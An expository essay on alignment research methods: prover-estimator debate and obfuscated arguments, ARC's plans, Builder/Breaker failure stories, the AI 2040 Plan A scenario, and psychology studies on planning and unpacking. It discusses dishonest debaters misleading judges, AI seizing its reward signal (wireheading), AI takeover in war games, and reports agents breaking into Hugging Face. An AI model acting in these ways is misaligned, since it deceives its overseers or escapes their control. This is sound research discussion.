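AI safety via debate, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018, is another proposal in the same family as iterated amplification. As *When Debate Fails* (Guan and Hou, 2026) summarises it, two AI systems defend opposing answers to a question and split their claims into smaller ones until a weaker judge can tell who is right. The judge only has to check the point where the debaters finally disagree, not the whole solution.

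Irving and his colleagues proved that a judge with limited time could use debate to settle any problem in PSPACE, the large class of problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. The proof assumes that both debaters play perfectly, but a real debater may not always be able to find the false step in an opponent's argument.

In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano identified the resulting problem in 2020, during a project in which people held many practice debates. A dishonest debater can make an obfuscated argument, which contains a flaw that nobody in the debate can locate. In Guan and Hou's example, a debater makes an easy arithmetic claim depend on a discrete logarithm, which no known general method can compute quickly.

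Suppose the argument has 1,000 steps, one of which is false, and all of them look equally sound. The honest debater may know that the conclusion is wrong, but if she challenges a step at random, she has one chance in 1,000 of picking the false one. If the judge instead rejected any long argument that a debater called flawed, even when the debater couldn't locate the flaw, a dishonest debater could defeat every long, correct argument by calling it flawed.

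Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, tried to fix this by changing what the second debater does. A prover splits its claim into subclaims, and an estimator gives the probability that each is true. The prover then picks the subclaim whose estimate it rates as least accurate and splits that one. They repeat this until a claim is simple enough to check.

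The estimator can express doubt without finding the flaw. If it gives each of the 1,000 steps a 99.9% chance of being true, and treats them as independent, the chance that all of them are true is

0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 37%.

To win, the prover must show that the estimator is wrong about some particular step. A dishonest prover that can't locate the flaw in its own argument will struggle to do so.

The same doubts would defeat a correct argument that needs all 1,000 steps. The guarantee therefore requires stability, meaning small changes in the subclaims' probabilities must not greatly change the verdict on the main claim. A conclusion that rests on several independent measurements could meet this condition, but a long proof that a single error would invalidate might not in its original form.

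A second condition, A-provability, is that the prover can correctly answer the claims that come up. Irving explains in a comment that stability is not enough because a mathematical re-encoding can turn almost any problem into one with plenty of independent evidence, but the prover may be unable to answer the new claims. The third condition is that training produces an estimator that responds to the prover about as well as possible.

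Guan and Hou tested whether small language models could learn these roles. The models debated questions about passages several thousand words long, and larger models checked the final claims. Guan and Hou trained the estimator to reduce its Brier score, (p − y)², where p is the probability it gives a claim and y is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. They rewarded the prover for exposing bad estimates and for reaching correct answers.

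Neither role improved reliably. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, and the prover hardly changed during training. In a sample debate after training, the prover's subclaims drifted from the original question, and the estimator gave nearly every claim a probability of about 50%. Models with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters did no better than the original 1-billion-parameter model.

Guan and Hou say that this does not refute the protocol, although they attribute the failure to a structural mismatch between its incentives and how models learn. Their experiment cannot establish that the mismatch caused the failure, because the models were small, the debates were shallow, and the prover often could not produce a coherent argument. Guan and Hou also did not measure obfuscation. The result shows that the third condition is not easy to meet, but it provides little evidence about whether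 the repair works when capable models meet it.

According to Irving, later experiments on debate and similar methods have generally been too weak to detect obfuscated arguments. UK AISI, Britain's AI Security Institute, lists further open problems with prover-estimator debate. The estimator needs more computation as the debate gets deeper and the number of subclaims grows. Debaters also can't answer each other with counterarguments, as they could in the original version. Even if all these problems were solved, UK AISI's *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* also requires good human input and guarantees about how well training explores possible behaviour.

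The repair replaces a vague hope that truth is easier to defend than falsehood with conditions researchers can examine one at a time. A researcher who relied on the 2018 proof should have lowered her confidence in 2020. How much of that confidence she should regain depends mainly on how many of the questions she cares about have stable arguments, which nobody has measured.

### The Alignment Research Center in 2026

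Christiano founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit, and returned to lead it in 2026. ARC still refers readers to an earlier report, *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, for its research methodology, but it now works mostly on explaining how neural networks compute. *Returning to ARC* (Christiano, 2026) describes a plan to explain why a model behaves as it does in training, use the explanation to predict its behaviour in new situations, and then train it to improve the predicted behaviour.

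He says the plan rests on two bets. One is that every regularity in a computation has a good explanation, which he thinks very likely. The other, to which he gives less than even odds, is that finding the explanation for what a network does is not much harder than training the network.

ARC's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), a staff member's personal account, goes through the parts of the plan. ARC's main success so far is an algorithm that estimates the average output of simple networks with random weights more efficiently than by running them on many random inputs. Trained networks are harder because training builds structure into them. The writer says that ARC does not fully understand even one non-trivial example of using such structure to improve an estimate, and that continued failure would be "a huge red flag". He also cannot say how ARC would detect a model that gives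 good-looking answers for the wrong reasons.

The account includes a failure story of the kind Christiano described in 2021. Most cryptographers believe that it is possible to scramble a program so thoroughly that nobody can learn anything from its code beyond what it does. If someone scrambled a network's weights in this way, ARC's analysis would be hopeless. To fix this, ARC proposes watching the network throughout training and recording each structure as it forms. The plan would then also depend on access to the training process, which an auditor who received only the finished model would not have.

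Christiano gives ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. He thinks that if the effort fails, there is a significant chance they will know within 6 to 12 months. In a comment on his essay, he adds that ARC cannot yet fully explain even the simplest networks. He wrote the essay partly to recruit staff, which makes the low figure more credible. He also joined the boards of OpenAI and its nonprofit in September, according to Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026).

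His earlier estimate of 25–50% was for finding a strategy that looked sound on paper, with no deadline. The new estimate of 10% is for a specific method that works on models trained on real data and is ready in time, so the lower number does not show that he has lost confidence.

### Plausible failures and probable ones

The main objection to Christiano's method is that a plausible failure may still be very unlikely. In 2021 he rejected human feedback and iterated amplification because each had a failure story. Yet in *Returning to ARC* he gives only a 20–30% chance that existing alignment and control methods will break down before broadly superhuman AI. By "break down" he means that developers could no longer use them to get competitive work from an AI without it taking over. He adds that a takeover could still happen in the other 70–80% of cases, because developers may apply workable methods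 badly.

Abram Demski, another alignment researcher, addresses this objection in *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion*. ARC's report on eliciting latent knowledge presented its method as a dialogue between a Builder, who makes proposals, and a Breaker, who looks for counterexamples. Demski treats this as a cooperative game. Both players want a plan that rests on a few clearly stated and highly plausible assumptions, and each takes responsibility for a different kind of error.

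He warns that the Breaker's counterexamples are not predictions. Researchers often raise the possibility that an AI trained on rewards will seize control of the reward signal, which they call wireheading. They mean that the rewards cannot rule it out, because an AI that pursues the reward itself may behave just as well in training as one that pursues what its developers intended. A plan would be about equally bad whether it needed the AI to wirehead or needed it not to.

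The game also works with probabilities. If the Builder's plan requires at least one of several coin tosses to land heads, the Breaker can object that they might all land tails. With 10 coins, this has a probability of 1 in 1,024, which may be too high when the outcome is a catastrophe. With a billion coins, the Builder can ignore it. Demski adds that one unlikely counterexample may suggest many more like it. If a plan has 100 independent ways to fail, each with a probability of 0.5%, the chance that at least one occurs is

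1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰ ≈ 39%.

A researcher who dismissed each story separately would badly underestimate the danger.

The commenter TurnTrout objects that in practice the game misleads researchers. Each time they treat a speculative danger as decisive, they give up a simple approach for a more complicated one, until they are exploring "a tiny and contorted part of solution-space". In his example, researchers train an AI by rewarding it for approaching diamonds. The Breaker says the AI might learn to care about the reward process instead, and the researchers conclude that basic reinforcement learning won't work. TurnTrout would rather find out which training conditions make an AI care about the reward process, and he thinks experiments on current systems could remove much of the uncertainty.

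Demski replies that the Builder is free to make exactly that argument, and that running an experiment is a legitimate next move. TurnTrout accepts this and says his complaint was about how he had seen people play the game, not about its ideal form. They still disagree about how much experiments can show. Demski doubts that observations of today's systems will reliably carry over to much more capable ones. If he is right, a reassuring experiment may be weak evidence about the systems that matter most. TurnTrout expects the early stages of training to shape what an AI comes to value, which would mean that researchers who discard a method because of an untested story may be throwing away their best option.

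Christiano told Filan that he is "pretty lax" about how realistic his stories are at this stage, because he uses them to search for better algorithms and the simplest cases are the easiest to work with. In *My research methodology*, he defends stories about unrealistically simple networks by arguing that real networks will probably do some similar reasoning, and that a technique that fails in a simple case is unlikely to succeed in a complicated one. He also wanted experiments to run in parallel, partly because he saw perhaps a 50% chance that theory would produce no big insights.

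That is a good reason to keep looking for a better algorithm after finding an unlikely failure story, but not to treat the current algorithm as doomed. Suppose a researcher gives a proposal a 60% chance of working. She then finds a failure story she had not allowed for, and gives it a 10% chance of happening even if everything else goes right. The proposal has failed Christiano's test, but her estimate falls only to 0.60 × 0.90 = 54%. If she then concludes from an experiment that the story is half as likely as she thought, her estimate rises to 57%, and the proposal still fails the test.

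## Testing policy plans by writing them out as scenarios

Christiano rejects an algorithm if he can tell one plausible story in which it fails. *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* (2025) recommends that whoever proposes an AI policy should instead write one plausible story in which it makes the world better. The paper comes from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo. In this exercise, which the group calls scenario scrutiny, the writer goes through the coming years period by period and describes what governments, companies and AI systems would do under the policy.

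Kokotajlo told the legal publication Lawfare in August 2026 that many plans fail when someone games them out like this, or at least prove to have problems their backers had not noticed. He was talking mainly about ambitious plans for handling AI as a whole, not the text of particular bills. He did not say how many plans had been tested, and he was there to discuss his own scenario, so the claim is a practitioner's impression.

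### Asking what happens next

Writers keep asking what happens next and whether the world is in equilibrium. In equilibrium, every actor is already doing what best serves its interests, given its constraints and what the others are doing. If a country in the story ignores an obvious advantage, the writer has to explain why. For example, an international treaty on AI safety may look stable in outline until the writer asks what each signatory would gain by breaking out of it.

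Many AI strategies include the goal of beating China to AGI. The AI Futures Project quotes the writer Gwern, who asks what the United States would do with a one-year lead. It could sabotage Chinese projects, license the technology to China, or simply enjoy a year of fast growth. The goal doesn't specify which, but anyone writing a scenario about the year after the victory has to decide what the United States does.

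Writing out a scenario can also show that a policy would have little effect, as with legal liability for AI developers. Suppose an American company must choose between letting a possibly misaligned system run its research and losing a two-month lead over a Chinese rival. The threat of lawsuits hardly affects what happens next. The project concedes that liability may suit someone who mostly fears criminals misusing AI, or who proposes it as part of a larger package. To test a partial measure, the writer can add it to a scenario of the future they expect. If it makes no difference, they can see how much they must change the scenario before it does.

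A policy that passes scenario scrutiny may still be a bad one. The project compares a scenario to the blueprint in a construction bid, which a client should demand but should not treat as a reason to award the contract. Scrutiny can lower confidence in a policy for good reasons, but the project warns that writing can also create false confidence. An author who has been concrete about most of a story may feel surer of all of it, including the parts they glossed over, and people tend to rate easily imagined events as more likely.

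### The agreement in Plan A

The AI Futures Project's main test of the method is *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario it published in July 2026. The project presents it as a recommendation, unlike its previous scenario, AI 2027, which was a forecast. In the story, if nobody had intervened, companies would have built superintelligence by 2030, meaning AI that is better than the best humans at everything, as well as faster and cheaper. Instead, the United States and China agree to slow down, and superintelligence arrives in 2040.

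Scott Alexander, a blogger who wrote some of the text, explains the ground rules in *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The authors let America choose wisely by fiat, but everyone else has to behave believably, which includes trying to thwart America when they have a reason to. Events then run roughly as follows:

- **2027:** Congress passes a transparency law and other modest reforms, and the race continues.
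- **2028:** AI dominates the presidential election. The candidates debate five options, from racing on (Plan D) to shutting AI development down (Plan S).
- **2029:** The new president makes the agreement with China. Training stops for about six months while the two countries set up inspections.
- **Early 2030s:** Companies resume training in monitored data centres, under a ceiling on capabilities that both governments raise together.
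- **Mid-2030s:** Development pauses at AI that matches or beats top human experts. Huge numbers of these systems work on alignment under strict controls.
- **2040:** With alignment apparently solved, the AIs go on to build superintelligence.

Neither government trusts the other, so the agreement has to work even if both try to cheat. They need to jointly control the supply of new AI chips, share knowledge of where the existing ones are, and have inspectors in the data centres that house them. According to Alexander, the project estimates that the governments could find 98.5% of existing chips, because few factories make them, most are in enormous data centres, and many of the rest can be traced through sales records. The plan also requires companies to publish what they do in their training data centres, though conversations with customers would stay private. Outsiders could then check the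 research for danger, and companies that had fallen behind could catch up.

The year 2040 is a compromise. A longer delay would give researchers more time for alignment but also give the agreement more time to collapse. Alexander points out that the American-Russian START treaties lasted a few decades, while the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran barely lasted two years. A secret effort using the missing 1.5% of chips would also catch up eventually, though the project calculates that this would take more than a decade.

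All of this depends on China wanting an agreement. In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an interview recorded in July 2026, Kokotajlo says that China's leaders probably don't worry much about losing control of AI and probably believe that time is on their side. He expects them to refuse an agreement unless they change their minds about at least one of these.

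Plan A also depends on dangerous AI continuing to require many chips. A commenter on the AI Futures Project announcement argued that researchers who can publish freely may find an algorithm efficient enough to run a superhuman AI on modest hardware, which data centre inspectors would not notice. The commenter wanted to restrict publication, whereas Plan A calls for transparency. A reply from the project's side said restrictions would have some benefits but would make it harder for the public to judge the risks. Even if that is right, the plan could still fail if someone finds such an algorithm.

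Some of the danger comes from the slowdown itself, because the world keeps building chips while the agreement lasts. If the agreement then breaks down, the new race will go faster than the old one would have. Tom Davidson, of the research organisation Forethought, calls these chips "dry tinder". Kokotajlo's rough guess is that ten times as much computing power makes AI research three times faster, so a hundredfold increase makes it about ten times faster. If the step from automated AI research to superintelligence would have taken a year when the agreement began, it would take about five weeks after a hundredfold increase.

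Plan A addresses this problem with a fail-safe that lets either the United States or China destroy the data centres built since the agreement. Each country would have kill switches for the other's. In case someone had sabotaged the switches, the United States would build its new data centres in Mongolia and China would build in Canada, where the rival could easily seize them. Kokotajlo expects the owners to destroy their chips rather than let the rival take them. An outline that said only "slow down by agreement with China" would reveal neither the problem nor the need for such a drastic remedy.

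### The estimates and whether they fit together

According to 80,000 Hours, the authors put the chance that governments adopt something like Plan A at 5–20%. Even if governments do adopt such a plan, Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15%.

A member of the team gave two more estimates in an online exchange with a sceptic, who thought that millions of expert-level AIs would lead to superintelligence within a few years whatever the rules. Both estimates assume that the agreement has begun and cover the period up to 2040. The team member put the chance that a covert project reaches AI better than top human experts without detection at around 10%, and the chance that the agreement dissolves or becomes significantly degraded at more like 50%. The first estimate is low partly because a covert project would have about a thirtieth of the computing power that the leading companies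 had before the agreement, which by Kokotajlo's rule would make its research about five times slower.

The 50% is hard to square with the 15%. Suppose every catastrophe under Plan A came from a broken agreement. The chance of catastrophe after a breakdown would then be

0.15 / 0.50 = 30%.

If some catastrophes have other causes, it must be lower still, and Kokotajlo thinks the plan is most likely to fail because regulators wrongly approve a dangerous system while the agreement is in force. But he also thinks that under today's race conditions, AI systems would probably turn against people. Both estimates can be right only if a world in which the agreement has broken down is much safer than the present one.

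The 15% estimate might be reasonable. Kokotajlo argues that by the time an agreement broke down, researchers would know more about alignment, and governments and the public would be better prepared. A "significantly degraded" agreement may also be far from a full race. But he describes a breakdown as "quite messy and quite bad", and a reader who thought a breakdown had a 50% chance of leading to catastrophe would get a 25% risk from breakdowns alone. The 15% therefore depends heavily on how much a few years of agreement would help even if the agreement later collapsed.

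### What changed the authors' minds

Writing the scenario exposed at least one hidden dependency. The authors wanted the United States and China to pause before AI became better than the best human programmers. When they reached that point in the story, they realised that a robust agreement would be much harder without technology for checking that both sides complied, much of which did not exist. They went back and added an earlier crash programme to develop it, and moved this work up their list of real-world policy priorities.

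Kokotajlo has since said that the plan doesn't strictly require the technology. Inspectors could walk through the data centres and confirm by hand that the chips were cold and switched off. But the world would lose the services those chips provide until monitoring equipment was ready, perhaps 6 to 18 months later.

Kokotajlo's main regret is that almost nothing important happens in the scenario until the agreement with China. He now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then ask China to do the same, because China would take the offer more seriously from a government that had already made sacrifices. He also gives about even odds that the agreement would come too late, since it begins in 2029 and his median estimate for the full automation of AI research is the end of 2028. Thomas Larsen, who led the work on Plan A, expected events to move more slowly. When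 80,000 Hours asked Kokotajlo what had changed his mind, he credited feedback from various people. Writing out the scenario may have helped indirectly by giving readers a specific order of events to object to.

The project has also run about 100 war games, in which players take the parts of governments, companies and AI systems. About ten began with the United States and China already agreeing in principle to something like Plan A, and these went much better on average. A few still ended badly. In roughly two games, the countries limited computing power without making research transparent. Few people could study the AI systems, and alignment research made little progress. A later American administration then lifted the limits, and misaligned AI took over.

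Those failures support Kokotajlo against some of his co-authors, who thought more ordinary audits would probably be enough. The evidence is weak, because there were few games and the plan's own authors organised them. The games also don't show whether governments would adopt the plan, since the players began by shaking hands on it. As a warning about how planners treat such results, Kokotajlo cites a Japanese war game held before the Battle of Midway in 1942. The player representing the Americans ambushed the Japanese fleet from the north and wrecked it. The planners dismissed the result because they assumed the Americans did not know they were coming. The Americans did know, and attacked much as the player had.

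Kokotajlo's estimate of adoption also changed in response to events after publication. Kevin Frazier, who interviewed him for Lawfare, said that after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, Kokotajlo raised his probability for Plan A from 15% to 18% and cut his probability for Plan D from 30% to 20%. Kokotajlo did not dispute this. Plan A gained only three percentage points, so most of the ten that Plan D lost did not go to Plan A. Earlier in the interview, Kokotajlo had also called it encouraging that 1,000 AI company employees had signed a petition for the government to be able to slow AI development, and that OpenAI and Anthropic had more or less endorsed it. These events are evidence about what governments might choose, but they are hardly evidence about whether Plan A would work if governments chose it.

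The authors report changes to the plan's contents and the order of events, but they do not say that writing the scenario lowered their confidence in the plan. They call it the least bad plan they know of, which is modest praise but doesn't show that they once thought better of it. To know whether their confidence also fell, we would need their estimates from before they started writing.

### Aims and predictions

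Richard Ngo, who criticised and helped improve drafts of Plan A, objects in *Selective optimism* that readers can't easily tell which parts of the scenario are goals and which are there for realism. He calls the scenario as a whole an optimistic forecast.

Larsen replied by pointing to a supplement that separates the aspirational parts from the realistic ones. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that he felt "a bit bad" about the confusion, which the authors had noticed before publication and could have done more to prevent. His rule is that everything in the story except the main recommendations is a prediction of what would follow. The rule leaves grey areas. In the scenario, the American government pays its citizens a dividend from the wealth AI creates and pays foreigners a smaller one. The authors recommend a dividend with some foreign aid, but they predict the unequal split and would prefer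 a more equal one.

Mowshowitz, who supports serious work on Plan A but does not endorse it as written, thinks the problem has no good solution. He says that anyone who tells a story has to choose one path and balance hope against realism, and that having no scenario would be clearly worse. Ngo suggested removing the dates because people might fixate on 2040. Mowshowitz similarly replied that critics would immediately mock a timeline without dates.

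They also disagree about whether to describe the situation as a race with China. Ngo fears that Plan A reinforces the idea of a race, which he considers harmful because a country that loses control of its AI has not won anything. Larsen answers that people in Washington already think in terms of a race. Mowshowitz also dislikes the framing but expects that most readers would dismiss a scenario without it as unrealistic. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that Ngo may be right.

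Ngo's main objection matters when estimating the plan's chances. If no American president would propose the agreement, the plan is unlikely to be adopted, as the authors already believe, but it could still work once adopted. Some critics instead dispute the prediction that China would agree. They argue that China would accept equality with the United States but reject an agreement that locks in an American lead in computing power, as Plan A does. If they are right, negotiations would fail even under the wisest possible president. Kokotajlo says that the exact terms are open to bargaining. Mowshowitz doubts that this helps much, because an American government would want a lot in return for giving up its lead, although he adds that desperate times could change what both sides accept.

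Mowshowitz's defence justifies the story but does not fully justify the estimate. A story can follow only one path, but its writers can still mark each event as a recommendation or a prediction and give a probability for each prediction. The supplement provides some of this information, but someone who reads only the story will struggle to tell what they would have to disbelieve to reject the plan.

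### One path and the whole plan

Even a good plan will almost certainly not unfold as its scenario describes. Suppose a story passes ten points at which events could go differently, and at each one the author picks a development with a 70% chance, given everything before it. The chance that all ten happen as written is

0.7¹⁰ ≈ 2.8%.

Every further detail lowers this number or leaves it unchanged. A critic who points out that the story is very unlikely is therefore correct, but has not yet said anything about the plan, because the plan might also succeed along many of the paths that the author did not write. Its chance of success adds up all of them:

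P(success) = sum over all paths of P(path) × P(success | path).

The written path contributes at most 2.8 percentage points. The rest has to come from other paths, so a plan's strength depends largely on what happens when events depart from the written one. Suppose a plan has three requirements, each with a 60% chance of being met if the earlier ones were. Without any fallback, its chance of success is 0.6³, or about 22%. If a fallback works in half of the failures at each stage, the chance of getting through a stage is 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8, and the plan's chance rises to 0.8³, or about 51%. Someone who multiplies only the probabilities in the main story will miss this. That is one way to commit the multiple-stage fallacy, which is making an event look improbable by splitting it into stages and giving them probabilities that are too low.

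For this reason, the AI Futures Project says that policies should work in many plausible worlds besides the one in the story, and that it writes several scenarios with different starting conditions and branch points. Plan A includes short scenarios for the rival options, along with branches in which regulators approve a dangerous system or China cheats aggressively. If alignment remains unsolved in the late 2030s, the pause can continue indefinitely. Kokotajlo, one of its authors, says he would lean towards Plan S if he became convinced an agreement could stay stable for decades, and towards something faster if a ten-year slowdown meant simply trusting China not to cheat.

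*AI Scenarios 2030*, from Britain's Government Office for Science, combines six critical uncertainties about AI in different ways to describe five contrasting futures, leaving out any policy response from the British government. Officials can then test one policy in all five. This protects them better against becoming attached to a single future, but it does less to expose a missing step in a long plan, because none of the scenarios follows a policy from its first year to its last.

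Fallbacks also have their own conditions, and several may depend on the same one. In Plan A, the low estimate for a covert project and the fail-safe for a broken agreement both depend on the two governments knowing where nearly all the chips are. If they had found only 90% of the chips instead of 98.5%, the hidden share would be almost seven times larger. A covert project could then move faster, and destroying the new data centres would leave more hidden computing power intact.

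## What experiments show about planning and confidence

The AI Futures Project recommends writing plans out in detail but warns that doing so can make an author too sure of the result. Psychologists have studied how detail affects confidence, mostly by asking people to predict how long ordinary tasks will take. Detail makes people more cautious in some of these experiments and more optimistic in others, and either change can make an estimate less accurate.

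### The planning fallacy

In 1979, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky described the planning fallacy, in which people confidently expect a project to go as planned even though they know that most similar projects have run late. They attributed this to people taking the inside view and neglecting how long similar tasks have taken.

Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, asked 37 psychology students who were finishing their honours theses to predict when they would submit. Their best estimates averaged 33.9 days. They actually took an average of 55.5 days, excluding four students who still had not submitted two semesters later. Only 30% finished by their best-estimate date.

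The students also predicted when they would finish if everything went as poorly as it possibly could. Fewer than half finished even by then. These pessimistic predictions averaged 48.6 days, later than the best estimates, but they were no more accurate. They missed the real date by an average of 23.2 days, compared with 22.6 for the best estimates, because some students now predicted a date that was too late rather than too early.

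Predictions can do well on one measure of accuracy and badly on another. Bias is the gap between the average prediction and the average result. Discrimination is how well predictions separate the high results from the low ones. The thesis students had a large bias but good discrimination, since those who predicted a later date usually finished later (the correlation was 0.77). An alignment researcher could similarly rank five plans in the right order and still overestimate how well each would work.

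In another study, Buehler and colleagues recorded students thinking aloud as they predicted when they would finish their coursework. About 71% of the students' thoughts were about their plans for doing the work, 7% were about past experience, and 3% were about possible problems. The students were 84% sure on average that they would finish on time, but 44% did. When they explained earlier delays, they tended to blame outside, temporary causes, which gave them little reason to expect a delay this time.

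In one experiment, students stopped underestimating how long their tasks would take when they had to connect their predictions with their past experience. People who predicted how long somebody else would take overestimated instead. If the same is true of research plans, an outside critic's low estimate of a plan's chances is not necessarily more accurate than the author's high one.

### Why the choice of what to unpack matters

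Unpacking means breaking a task or event into its parts before estimating its duration or probability. *Support Theory* (Tversky and Koehler, 1994) proposes that people assign probabilities to descriptions of events, so two descriptions of the same event can get different probabilities. Naming an event's parts usually makes it seem more likely. *Bigger Not Better* (Peetz, Buehler and colleagues) gives the example that people find death from natural causes more likely when they consider cancer, heart disease and kidney failure separately than when they estimate it as a whole.

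In one experiment, Tversky and Koehler ruled out the explanation that listeners take such a list as a hint that these causes are common. Participants took the last digit of their own telephone number and estimated the percentage of couples with that many children. The digit was unrelated to family size, so it couldn't serve as a hint, but the estimates for the different digits still added up to more than 100%.

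In the theory, each description has some amount of support, meaning how strong the evidence for it seems to the person judging. For a plan that either succeeds or fails,

judged P(success) = support for success / (support for success + support for failure).

Suppose success has 6 units of support and failure has 4, so a researcher gives the plan a 60% chance of success. She then lists the ways it could fail, which raises the support for failure to 6, and her estimate drops to 6/12, or 50%. If she had instead listed the ways it could succeed, and this had raised the support for success to 9, her estimate would have risen to 9/13, or about 69%. If she makes both lists, her estimate is 9/15, which is 60% again. She could reach any of these estimates without learning anything new.

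Carlsmith's and Soares's arguments multiply the probabilities of conditions that must all hold, whereas support theory concerns alternative ways for one thing to happen. Listing a plan's steps can raise someone's estimate of its success if they picture each step going well, or lower it if they look for ways each step could fail.

Listing examples of an event can also make it seem less likely. Hadjichristidis, Summers and Thomas, in *Unpacking Estimates of Task Duration*, describe a 2004 experiment in which people judged death from "pneumonia, diabetes, cirrhosis, or any other disease" to be less probable than death from disease. They favour the explanation that people concentrate on the listed examples, which are weaker than the ones people would have thought of themselves. A list of unusual ways for an AI plan to fail could therefore reassure a reader who would otherwise have thought of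 ordinary ones.

### Breaking tasks into parts

In a 2004 experiment, Justin Kruger and Matt Evans asked people how many days their Christmas shopping would take. Some answered directly, and others first listed everyone they planned to buy a gift for. Hadjichristidis and colleagues report that the people who made a list generally predicted more days.

In another experiment, people estimated how long it would take to format a document. According to Peetz and colleagues, those who first listed the separate steps, such as adding italics and special characters, predicted a longer time and were less likely to underestimate. In a third task, people imagined getting ready for a dinner date. Wiese, Buehler and Griffin (2016) note in *Backward planning* that listing the steps, known as unpacking, had less effect on tasks with few parts.

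Kruger and Evans consistently found less bias after unpacking, but discrimination usually did not improve. Their participants had all been too optimistic, so anything that lengthened the estimates would have reduced the bias. The experiments could not show whether people had corrected a mistake or just added time.

Hadjichristidis and colleagues gave 152 Italian students a plain dictionary entry and a formatted copy, and asked how long it would take to make the plain one match. They varied which parts of the formatting the question mentioned. Students whose question mentioned italics and bold type, which are quick to add, gave shorter estimates than students whose question mentioned no parts. Students whose question mentioned special phonetic characters gave the longest estimates, but these were not reliably longer than the estimates from students whose question mentioned no parts.

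Predictions also depended on where the named step came in the sequence. In a version of the dating task, students asked to think about taking off their jogging clothes, the first step, predicted that getting ready would take longer than did students asked to think about a later step, putting on the clothes they had chosen. The second group listed about as many activities as the first but allowed less time for each. Hadjichristidis and colleagues think people imagine what comes after the named step more fully than what comes before it. Naming steps that people would have thought of anyway made no difference.

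Given these results, the effect of detail on a plan depends partly on which details its author writes down. Readers of an alignment plan that dwells on the final deployment may skim over the training and testing that come first, though nobody in these studies judged a plan's chance of success.

### Larger estimates are not always better ones

Peetz and colleagues tested whether unpacking changes predictions that are already about right, a question Kruger and Evans could not answer. Participants predicted their spending, either directly or after listing the expenses they expected, and later reported what they had spent. The averages below are in local currency.

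| Spending on | Predicted directly | Actual | Predicted after a list | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The coming week (first study) | 83 | 131 | 170 | 173 |
| A weekend | 60 | 73 | 117 | 79 |
| A holiday | 416 | 489 | 624 | 517 |
| The coming week (final study) | 112 | 150 | 179 | 180 |
| A single event, such as a dinner | 48 | 51 | 105 | 80 |

People who predicted their spending for a week directly spent far more than they expected, and making a list removed that error. For weekends, holidays and single events, direct predictions were already closer to actual spending, and people who made a list overestimated what they would spend. Making a list raised the average prediction in every row, whether or not the direct prediction was too low.

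The lists were not very accurate either. In the first study, people bought only about half of what they had listed. For weekend spending, the correlation between predicted and actual amounts was 0.80 without a list and 0.19 with one, although each group had only about 20 people. Some studies also lost many participants before the end; the first lost 53 of 119.

Making a list did not change people's confidence in their predictions. They rated it at around 5 out of 7 with or without a list. A researcher who cuts her estimate for a plan from 60% to 40% after unpacking it may be as sure of the new number as she was of the old one.

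### When planning makes people more optimistic

Buehler and Griffin found in 2003 that asking people for a detailed, concrete plan could make their predictions even more optimistic. Wiese and colleagues argue that plans tend to be simplified stories of success that leave out interruptions and other demands on a person's time. They also cite two studies from 1997 in which breaking a task down did not help. In an experiment with online workers, *Unpacking Planning Fallacy* (Huang, 2021) found no evidence that unpacking a to-do list reduced the planning fallacy.

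How far away a task is may help explain the mixed results. In *Tempering optimistic bias in temporal predictions*, Moher reports five studies in which unpacking affected predictions for the distant future less than predictions for the near future. Moher attributes this to people thinking about distant steps more abstractly. A plan for AI systems that nobody has built could have the same problem, because its author can list "verify the model's goals" as a step without picturing what anyone would do.

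Carney and Ülkümen, in *Completion Time Estimates Under Epistemic versus Aleatory Uncertainty*, suggest a different reason. Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge, as with a trivia question, and aleatory uncertainty comes from chance, as with a coin toss. The researchers had 1,150 people read an article that presented cooking as either a game of skill or a game of chance. Everyone then estimated how long a recipe would take, after seeing the same information written in either 5 steps or 15. The 15-step version led to longer estimates than the 5-step version only among people who had read about chance.

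Carney and Ülkümen think people who see a task as a matter of knowledge can take an extra step as a helpful instruction, while people who see it as a matter of chance can take it as another opportunity for bad luck. This could explain why two researchers react in opposite ways to the same detailed alignment plan. However, the statistical evidence for the difference was fairly weak (p = 0.04), and they did not measure how long the cooking took.

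Wiese and colleagues ran four experiments in which every participant planned a task backward, forward or in whatever order they liked, and then predicted how long before the deadline they would finish. Planning backward means starting from the finished task and working back to the present.

| Task | Backward | Forward | Any order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Getting ready for an imagined date | 31 minutes | 43 minutes | 45 minutes |
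| Writing an imagined 12-page paper | 2.3 days | 3.4 days | 3.8 days |
| Students' own projects | 2.8 days | 3.9 days | 4.0 days |
| Online workers' own projects | 2.6 days | 4.1 days | 3.3 days |

Backward planners expected to have less time to spare in all four experiments. In the last one, Wiese and colleagues also asked when people had actually finished. Among the 125 people who had finished, forward planners did so 1.9 days later than they had predicted, those who planned in any order 1.2 days later, and backward planners 0.2 days later.

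Wiese and colleagues credit the more cautious predictions for this improvement. In their figures, however, caution seems to account for only about half of it. Among those who finished, backward planners predicted finishing about two-thirds of a day later than the others did, and actually finished about three-quarters of a day earlier. Neither difference was statistically significant on its own. Some of the benefit may therefore have come from better work habits, which would help someone carry out an alignment plan but not judge whether it can work.

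The reason backward planning changes predictions is also unclear. In the first experiment, backward planners listed more steps and reported more new insights. These differences seemed to explain part of the effect there, but they did not explain it in the other three experiments.

People in the last experiment predicted almost exactly how many hours they would work (17.4 on average, against 17.3 reported), but they misjudged when they would finish, which also depends on interruptions and on when they start. Someone can therefore understand every part of a job and still predict the result badly because of outside factors. For a safety plan, these might include a competitor's release or a change of government.

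### Explaining how something works, and imagining that it failed

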